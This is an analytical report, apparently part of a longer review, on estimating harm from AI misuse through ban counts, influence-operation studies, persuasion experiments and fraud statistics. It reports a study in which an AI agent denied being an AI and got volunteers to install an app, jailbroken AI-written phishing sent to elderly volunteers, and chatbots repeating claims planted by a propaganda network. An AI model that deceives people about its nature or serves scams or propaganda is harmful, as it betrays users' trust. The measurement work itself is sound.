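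Ban totals depend on how hard a developer looks for misuse and what it bans people for, though not on which cases it finds interesting. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million in the second half. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. Misuse is unlikely to have grown that fast, but Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason. The notice for the first count lists only breaches of the Usage Policy as grounds for a ban, while the two later notices add the terms of service and the rules on which countries Claude serves. Anthropic also reversed 42,000 of the latest bans on appeal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses such totals in an index of incidents but cautions that companies that invest more in detection find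 more violations.

### A rise from 33% to 56%

Anthropic gave risk scores to 832 hacking accounts. Guru and colleagues report that the share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study year, which ran from March 2025 to March 2026, to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because random variation would rarely move the share by more than about seven percentage points if the accounts divided evenly between the two halves.

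Selection is a more serious possibility. The 832 accounts are a subset of the hacking accounts that Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues chose them because investigators had enough detail to classify the users' techniques. The table shows what the share of "riskier" accounts (those that scored medium or higher) would be in the second half under different assumptions, if Anthropic got no better at finding the other accounts.

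| What changed between the two half-years | Riskier accounts in the second half |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.5% |
| Anthropic became twice as likely to find a riskier account | 50.2% |
| Anthropic became 2.5 times as likely to find one | 56% |
| Detection doubled and the true share rose from 33.5% to 39% | 56% |

In the second row, the users are the same as before. Of every 1,000 accounts that Anthropic would have found in the first half, 335 were riskier and 665 were not. If Anthropic became twice as likely to find the riskier accounts, they would make up 670 out of 1,335, or about half. Better detection could therefore account for most of the reported rise. It could account for all of the rise only if Anthropic became 2.5 times as likely to find the riskier accounts. That would require Anthropic to have missed at least 60% of them at first, and nobody outside the company knows whether it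 did.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a change in what users asked for. Help with listing the accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and help with automated data theft 6.2% more common, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. This is consistent with a real shift towards attacks in progress, but the same techniques would also have become more common in Anthropic's data if the company had got better at spotting people already inside a network. The change is therefore not independent evidence of a real shift.

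Better detection could also have hidden part of a real rise, because a hacker whom Anthropic bans on the first day has less time to do anything that would score highly.

Anthropic could separate the explanations by running one fixed version of its detection tools over stored activity from both periods. It could also plant test accounts that imitate hackers of known skill, and record how many its staff and software catch each half-year. It could say how it found each account, since a rise among accounts reported by outsiders would depend less on its own tools. Investigating a random sample of all accounts would be the cleanest method, but it would be expensive because, if one account in 10,000 belonged to a malicious hacker, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten.

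Publishing the number of accounts in each risk tier would help only partly. If the same users had moved on to riskier activity, the number of low-risk accounts should have fallen. But the counts would be the same whether the number of riskier users doubled or the chance of catching them did.

The next comparison will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the kinds of behaviour that scored high in this study. This will tend to raise the share of riskier accounts even if users behave the same way.

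### Harm divided by exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to deal with growth in the use of AI by dividing harm by exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. An analyst first fixes a question of the form "among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

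1. *Direct measurement* from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. *A combination of partial sources*, such as surveys and company statistics.
3. *A range from experts*, if no public figures support an estimate.
4. *No estimate*, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Database counts give only a lower bound on harm, which can be far below the true figure. For 2024, the AI Incident Database had two American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 2.4 million such conversations took place.

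Their clearest example is driverless cars in the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

The crash reports are direct measurements, but the mileage is estimated. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using the 49% share alone would give roughly 230 million miles, and using the 68% share alone would give roughly 140 million. The crash rate would still have fallen in either case, to between 4.4 and 7.3 crashes per million miles.

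They call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure grew while harm per unit of exposure fell. If both had grown, they would call it "escalating". After allowing for errors in all four estimates, they give "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Someone who saw only the crash reports would have concluded that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

The method works much less well for misuse. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake investment scams, but classified neither. Attackers don't announce themselves and victims rarely report failed attempts, so there is no usable denominator. The numerator for cyberattacks was also unclear. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two years, while breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300.

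Comparing two periods cancels out a bias only if the bias is the same in both, which is why the method can't correct the trend in Anthropic's risk scores. But unlike an outside analyst, a developer knows how many accounts and conversations it hosts, so it could publish confirmed misuse per million conversations, with an estimate of how much misuse it misses.

### Starting from similar operations

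Base rates also help in judging a single case. An analyst who starts from the details of an operation, such as its grand plans and thousands of fake accounts, is likely to overestimate its effect, because failed operations often have those details too. It is safer to start from the known results of similar operations (a reference class) and then adjust for what is unusual about this one.

Suppose an analyst has records of 50 operations that ran their own fake news sites, and four of them broke out to a wider audience. The starting estimate of a new operation's chance of breaking out is 8%. Suppose the new operation also has regular space in an established newspaper, which is five times as common among operations that broke out as among those that didn't. The odds then rise from 4:46 to 20:46, a probability of 30%. If the records come from published reports, the analyst also has to adjust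 for selection. A selection ratio of three would lower the starting estimate to about 3% and the final one to about 13%.

Estimates based on only a few incidents are imprecise. The first five influence operations OpenAI reported all stayed in Category Two or below, but even if 45% of all operations went higher, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that a random sample of five included none of them.

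The average financial loss across a class of incidents can be very different from the typical loss. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study of large-scale phishing, found that a small group of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. If 95 gangs steal $10,000 each and five steal $2 million each, the typical gang takes $10,000 but the average is $109,500. An analyst needs the average to estimate the total harm from all 100 gangs, but judging a single gang requires evidence about whether it is one of the five, and its boasts to its own staff are weak evidence.

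### Estimating what nobody saw

If several developers compared their lists of operations, they could estimate how many all of them had missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If two independent lists contain A and B cases, and C cases appear on both, the estimated total is

N = A × B / C

The reasoning is that if the second list caught half of the cases on the first, it probably caught about half of all cases.

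*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to people killed by American police in 2015. It found 599 deaths only in a newspaper's database, 36 only in official statistics and 487 in both. The formula gives 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166 deaths, of which about 44 appeared in neither source.

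For AI misuse, imagine that one developer has found 60 operations and another 40, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 200, so the two developers together have missed 112. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for such an estimate, and AI misuse strains all of them:

- *Independence.* Being on one list must not make a case more likely to be on the other. But AI companies pass leads to one another. If the second developer found six of the 12 shared operations only because of tips from the first, removing them from its list gives 60 × 34 / 6, or 340 operations instead of 200.
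- *Correct matching.* Developers use different names for the same gang. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267, and false matches would lower it.
- *Equal chances of capture.* A gang that uses only one developer's model can't appear on the other's list. The estimate makes sense only for operations that use both, and it leaves out those that rely on open-weight models.
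- *A closed population.* Operations start, stop and change their names, so the lists should cover the same short period.

More lists help because analysts can then model how the lists depend on one another, but the estimate can depend on which model they choose. In *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) re-examined his estimate, based on six lists, that Britain had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different estimates.

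The nearest precedent in computer crime is *Fishing for phishes* (2007), which used two collections of phishing reports to estimate how much phishing there was. One difficulty was the complicated relationship between phishers and their sites. AI developers would likewise have to decide whether to count accounts, operations or the groups behind them.

Unseen operations may be smaller than the known ones, so counting them is not enough to estimate the harm they caused. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses the pattern of reporting and the death toll of each known incident to estimate how many incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. Developers could do the same for AI misuse if they knew the number of victims or the amount of money stolen in each known operation.

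### Small harms that add up

A scam that takes $40 from each of 25,000 people does as much financial harm as one that takes $1 million from a single company, but an analyst who reviews complaints one by one may dismiss all 25,000. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem by running ten incidents through eight criteria for deciding which ones authorities should hear about. In one incident, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the millions of images together rated four or five.

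Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding incidents together. By contrast, a 2024 EU regulation that supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. One of the thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. If the same faulty software caused forty failures that each affected 3,000 different clients, the combined total of 120,000 would exceed that threshold, although each failure alone would fall far below it.

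A developer could group misuse in the same way, for instance by counting every fraud that relied on one method of getting around a safeguard. This grouping is useful to a developer because a single fix would address every case in it. But the cause has to be specific, since one as broad as "the scammers used a chatbot" would combine thousands of cases with no common fix.

Grouping also helps show what AI added. Gomez and colleagues found that when harm is cumulative, an analyst can't tell from a single interaction whether it would have occurred without AI. The analyst can at least measure how a large group of interactions differs from a similar group that didn't involve AI.

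Some misuse is continuous, so there is no separate event to report. For such cases Gomez and colleagues recommend a practice from banking, in which a firm tracks its usual level of fraud and raises an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot developer that normally finds 200 scam accounts per million active accounts each month might investigate whenever the figure passes 300. But installing a better detector could raise the figure to 400 even with no new scammers. The developer would need to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while and adjust the tolerance for the difference.

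## Evidence from influence operations

Researchers have measured things about influence operations that developers' reports leave out, such as who sees the content and how much it changes their minds. They have also studied a real operation before and after it started using AI, which gives partial evidence of what it would have done without AI.

### A Russian news site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little except the name of the source. Around 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles instead, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes, including one explaining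 that an article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump as instructed.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They collected the 22,889 articles that the site posted from April to November 2023 and compared the two periods in three ways:

- *Output.* The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the rise.
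- *Range of topics.* A statistical model described each article as a mix of 28 topics. The average entropy of these mixes, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.29 to 0.45.
- *Persuasiveness.* In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about Ukraine, drawn from ten from each period, and rated their agreement with the main claim. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

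The entropy result is weaker evidence than it seems that the site's coverage broadened. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is topic i's share of an article, so an article on a single topic scores zero. A site with 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would therefore also average zero. The rise shows that individual articles became more mixed in topic. The site's new use of articles from mainstream sources, which the operators could now get rewritten with the slant they wanted, is better evidence of broader coverage.

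Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operation's budget, staff or something else changed at the same time. They also have no figures for how many people read the site. Its best-known successes were more than a dozen carefully invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated. The ordinary news served mainly to make the site look real, so much of the extra output was filler.

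The operators had been copying professional writing at almost no cost, and AI roughly matched its persuasiveness. AI might have added more over a weaker baseline, such as operators writing the articles themselves in a foreign language. The model was also an early one, so the survey is weak evidence of what current models could add.

### Who sees the content

If AI mainly helps influence operations produce more content, its effect depends on whether more people see that content. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied an operation that predates today's AI. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 presidential campaign and checked which posts from Russian accounts had appeared in the users' feeds.

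1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The totals imply that the other 90% had, on average, about ten Russian posts in their feeds over eight months. In the final month, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who identified as strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them would have voted for Trump anyway.

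Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Their central estimate is that the posts moved the vote by 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Even an effect at the pro-Trump end of that interval would probably have been too small to decide Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of them switched from Clinton to Trump, that would be about 0.16% of all voters, and since each switch changes the margin by two votes, the margin would move by about 0.33 points. This assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin were typical and voted at the same rate as everyone else.

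The study is observational, so other factors could have affected the relationship it measured. For example, people who were already moving towards Trump may have started following accounts that shared Russian posts. That would make the posts look more effective than they were, so the null result is somewhat more convincing. The study doesn't cover Facebook or the hacking of political opponents' emails, either of which could have had a larger effect.

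### How far a message moves people

Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot find much larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point agreement scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone had an effect of about seven points. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

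Two of their results suggest that an operator might lose little persuasive power through a ban. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points to its effect, so a less capable model that can't personalise its arguments well may not be much less persuasive. A method for selecting the most persuasive replies raised a small open-weight model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model on a laptop, where nobody could ban them.

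If people did the persuading instead of AI, part of the effect would still occur. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations, most of them about political issues. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, and AI moved them by 8.2 points more than that. AI also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, but this advantage disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it can make. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

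Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A change in opinion is also a poor guide to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An operation that mobilises existing supporters could therefore matter even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion.

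But the researchers paid all these people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 regular users to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A comparison group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

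The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points. About 40% of the covert group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage conversations about the economy. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full argument.

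The experiment simulates a company secretly steering its own chatbot. A foreign operator with fake accounts would probably find it even harder to hold people's attention for eight weeks, though one who drew them into a long argument might do better.

### An estimate for one operation

These studies provide rough inputs for estimating how many people an operation persuades:

lasting changes of mind = N × e × s

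N is the number of people the operation reaches, e is the share of them who change sides, and s is the share of that effect that lasts. The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016 is a useful example because its reach is well documented and its operators had no modern chatbots. The last column of the table shows how the total changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

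| Input | Low | Middle | High | Lasting changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 510,000 | 5.1 million | 32 million | 1,400 to 90,000 |
| Share who change sides | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7% | 2,000 to 143,000 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 14% | 40% | 100% | 5,000 to 36,000 |

The figures for reach come from Eady and colleagues: the 1% of American Twitter users who accounted for 70% of exposures, the 10% who accounted for 98%, and everyone who had at least one Russian post in their feed. Of the effect sizes, 0.1% is an assumption for posts that people mostly scroll past, 0.7% is about what studies have found for Facebook advertisements and campaign videos, and 7% is the effect of a message that people were paid to read. The shares of the effect that last come from the follow-ups after five to ten months and after one month, except for the 100%, which applies to posts that arrive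 just before the election.

The campaign changed about 14,000 minds if every input takes its middle value, about 70 if every input takes its low value, and 2.2 million if every input takes its high value. The highest figure isn't credible, because the top of Eady and colleagues' interval corresponds to only about 400,000 of the 51 million American Twitter users. Varying either reach or the effect per person across its range changes the total by a factor of more than 60, while varying persistence changes it by a factor of seven.

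The estimate also treats a one-point shift in average agreement as 1% of people changing sides. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved average answers by 12% of the scale but changed 21% of hypothetical votes, so this conversion could be wrong by a factor of about two.

The next table shows the same campaign with AI, using the middle values. I assume that output rises by as much as it did at DC Weekly and that the effect of each post stays the same, as it roughly did there.

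| What AI changes | Lasting changes of mind | Attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times as many posts, but no more people reached | 14,300 | 0 |
| 2.4 times as many posts and 10% more people reached | 15,700 | 1,400 |
| 2.4 times as many posts and 2.4 times as many people reached | 34,300 | 20,000 |
| The same posts, plus conversations with 1% of the people reached | 16,900 | 2,600 |

The 20,000 figure is probably far too high. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came from ordinary users' retweets, and writing more posts doesn't make people share them. The true figure for extra posts is more likely to be near those in the first two rows.

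In the last row, AI holds 51,000 conversations, each as persuasive as those in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders. The Russian organisation behind the campaign had about 400 people producing content, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At 14 minutes per conversation, they could have held all 51,000 in about 30 hours of work each, though the main difficulty, for the team or for AI, would be finding 51,000 people willing to argue with a stranger. If the team members were as persuasive as ordinary people, and their effects lasted equally well, they would have changed about 960 minds, which lowers the number attributable to AI to about 1,700.

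Many operations reach far fewer people. Claude helped a Russian state-media worker write one post that Anthropic matched to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. With the middle values, that post would have changed about six people's minds.

### The dispute over production cost

These estimates support the view that distribution and demand limit propaganda more than the cost of producing it. At its height, the 2016 Russian campaign published almost 1,000 items a week without modern AI. DC Weekly could already copy any number of articles before it used AI. People also have plenty of other political content and limited interest in it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

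*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI might therefore save a campaign between a quarter and a half of its costs, which is useful but much less than the fall in the cost of writing a message. The risk should grow as more people use chatbots.

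Others reply that production cost determines who can run an operation. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea says that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. Detector Media summarises a similar argument that hostile states no longer need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda.

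AI may also increase harm by enabling more influence operations. The before-and-after study of DC Weekly can't measure this effect, because the site existed before it adopted AI. Suppose AI lets 50 firms run influence operations instead of ten, and each operation changes 100 minds. AI is then responsible for 4,000 of the 5,000 changes, although no single operation has become more effective. This calculation assumes that the new operations find audiences of their own. If they compete for the same few thousand receptive people, the total may hardly rise. Testing whether AI has increased the number of operations would require counting them over several years and accounting for improvements in detection.

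Volume could also matter because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines whether AI could exploit this effect by rewording one message many times, so that the posts don't look like copies. This would work best on people who see the same claim repeatedly. In 2016, those people were mainly the small group with hundreds or thousands of Russian posts in their feeds, and many of them already agreed with the message.

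### Harms that persuasion studies miss

Some critics think persuasion is the wrong thing to measure. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* describes Chinese operations against Taiwan as attempts to change what feels normal online as well as to influence elections. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, reports a related concern that convincing fake text and images worsen a broader problem of trust. People who learn that fakes are common may start to doubt genuine evidence, even if no particular fake fooled them.

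Eady and colleagues accept that a campaign can succeed through the public's reaction to it. Their study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and seeing the candidates as further apart. It couldn't show how years of news about Russian interference affected confidence in elections. That effect would reach people who never saw a Russian post, so comparing exposed and unexposed users would miss it. It would also be hard to attribute to AI, because journalists, politicians and AI developers who issue warnings all contribute to the reaction.

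Harassment is easier to trace because it has named victims. The users behind the data-centre posts that OpenAI reported in June 2026 also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but it refused to write personal attacks. The refusal may have averted little harm, since anyone can write an insult by hand. Automation could still matter if it let a few people send thousands of insults.

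AI probably adds more to impersonation. The operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by the activist they were impersonating, so it could copy his style in conversations with his contacts. The accounts impersonating him also sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Investigators would learn very little about this case from an average change in opinion. They would need to know whether any of the contacts revealed something dangerous or acted on the false news, and whether the operators could have imitated him convincingly by hand.

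Polluted information sources challenge the argument about distribution in a different way, because propaganda can reach people through a search engine or chatbot they already use. Articles on the French agency's network of fake news sites were designed to improve the sites' search rankings. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported an audit in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time.

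The 33% applies only to the audit's test questions. If one in 10,000 conversations raised such a claim and the chatbot repeated it in a third of them, a service with a billion daily conversations would repeat it about 33,000 times a day. At one in ten million, it would do so about 33 times. Cheap production may matter more here than on social media, because an article that no person reads can still influence a chatbot's answer. To estimate how many false answers AI-written propaganda adds, researchers would need to remove it from the sources a chatbot searches and measure how often the chatbot still gives those answers.

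## Evidence from fraud

Fraud is the best test of whether anyone can estimate the harm from AI misuse, because most of its harm is financial, and banks, payment companies and the police already count the losses.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also gives totals for complaints that it labels "AI related". The averages in the table are losses divided by complaints.

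| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
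| Tech support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |

The label means only that a complaint mentions AI. It would include a complaint from someone who bought shares in a fictitious AI company, even if the scammers never used a chatbot, but would miss one from someone who spent months messaging a scammer and never suspected that ChatGPT had written the replies.

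The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would also exist if most scammers didn't use AI. Interviews with scammers are better evidence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asian compounds that rely on trafficked labour. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. The 34 aren't a random sample of scammers, but fewer than 3% of romance-fraud complaints to IC3 mention AI, so the "AI-related" label probably misses most use of AI.

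The use of AI in a fraud also doesn't mean that AI caused the whole loss. Suppose gangs used AI in frauds that made up 80% of the $929 million lost to romance fraud. If AI raised the takings from those frauds by 10%, it caused about $68 million of the losses, and if it raised them by 2%, about $15 million. The FBI's $19 million figure measures something else, so it falls between these estimates only by coincidence.

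Average losses are also a poor guide to what AI adds. AI-related complaints involve nearly twice the average loss, largely because 19% of them concern investment fraud, compared with 7% of all complaints. In romance and tech support fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost less than average.

Official totals also leave out losses that victims never report. The FBI writes that shame and fear often keep victims of sextortion (threats to publish sexual images) from reporting it, and the same feelings probably deter victims of romance fraud. If victims reported half of all romance-fraud losses to IC3, the true total would be $1.9 billion, and if they reported a quarter, it would be $3.7 billion.

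Two estimates of British romance-fraud losses in 2025 differ widely, and neither gives a share for AI. UK Finance, the banking trade body, put the losses at £39.2 million, according to Financial Planning Today. A notice on Wrotham Parish Council's website, *Stay alert* (2026), gives more than £102 million. The lower figure covers payments that victims authorised through their banks, while the higher one seems to come from victims' own reports. A UK Finance official told FStech, in *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, that AI was making investment fraud easier, but the article includes no measurement of this effect.

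Unlike AI developers, British banks publish an estimate of the harm they avert. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, "equivalent to 70p in every £1" of attempts. That share is right only for unauthorised fraud, such as purchases with stolen cards, which cost £703 million. Including the £576 million that victims were tricked into sending lowers it to 57p. Even the lower share may overstate the losses averted, because a thief whose payment a bank blocks may succeed with another card.

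The FBI credits Operation Level Up, which counters cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how much more the victims would have paid without the intervention.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Experiments can measure what AI adds more directly, because researchers decide who gets which message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of phishing email:

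- *Ordinary spam*, lightly edited to get past spam filters. 12% clicked the link.
- *An email by human experts*, offering research work. 54% clicked.
- *AI emails*, which a program wrote after searching the web for information about each person. 54% clicked.
- *AI emails with human corrections.* 56% clicked.

The AI messages therefore worked far better than ordinary spam but no better than the experts' messages. But with about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

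The larger gain was in time. Researching one person and writing a personal email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the program did it for about four cents. For 1,000 targets, that is 560 hours of work against $40. But the experts whose email did equally well wrote one message and sent it to their whole group, so in this trial AI saved much less than half an hour per person. Heiding and colleagues expect a single message to work less well on a larger and more varied audience, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

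A later trial tested older people instead of students. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. No group received human-written emails, so the trial shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than the phishing they already receive.

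Two studies measured opinions instead of clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than archived phishing emails, and the more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. The comparison favors the AI-written emails, because the archive contains mass mailings that nobody had tailored to the reader. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested four levels of workplace detail in AI-written emails and asked people whether they would open the link. People are likely to be more careful when answering a survey about a suspicious email than when clearing their inbox.

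None of these studies measured whether anyone lost money. A recipient who clicks may close the fake login page, or the bank may stop the payment. If one click in 20 leads to a loss, a 54% click rate means that 2.7% of recipients lose money, and AI's advantage over ordinary spam shrinks from 42 percentage points to 2.1.

### A week of messages from a stranger

Romance scams depend on long conversations, which a phishing trial can't test. Gressel and colleagues had volunteers text with two strangers every day for a week. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that made typing errors, took time to reply and denied being an AI. The volunteers believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

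Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) did what the AI asked and 18% (about four) did what the human asked. The participants also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

The comparison probably makes AI look better relative to real scammers than it is. The staff were doing this as part of their normal jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some people may have wanted one more than the other. Complying cost nothing, whereas in real scams senior specialists make the final demand for money. The interviewees said gangs consider this stage too important to leave to AI.

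The last column of the table gives the lower limit on the probability of necessity, assuming that the people in each group were otherwise alike.

| Trial | What AI was compared with | Success with AI | Success without AI | Least share of successes that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam | 54% | 12% | 78% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Expert email | 54% | 54% | 0% |
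| Heiding and Lermen | Nothing | 11% | – | Unknown |
| Gressel and colleagues | Briefly trained staff | 46% | 18% | About 60% |

The first two rows describe the same AI emails. AI was essential to most of their successes if the attacker would otherwise have sent spam, but to none if the attacker would otherwise have hired an expert.

### Why scams that use AI earn more

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, compared the earnings of real scams. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million and received 35.1 transfers a day, while the others took $719,000 and received 3.89 transfers a day.

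Gang size alone could explain why gangs that buy AI tools earn 4.5 times as much as those that don't. Large gangs have more money to spend on tools, and they would earn more than small ones anyway. Suppose large gangs earn $4 million each and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 77% of the gangs that buy AI tools are large, and 6% of the rest are, average earnings come to about $3.2 million for the buyers and $710,000 for the rest, which is the same 4.5-fold gap.

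The two groups also aren't cleanly separated. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis identified AI users by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Chainalysis would therefore count a gang that uses a free ChatGPT account, or pays by card, in the group without AI. This could hide part of a real effect, so the true multiple could in principle be higher than 4.5 as well as lower.

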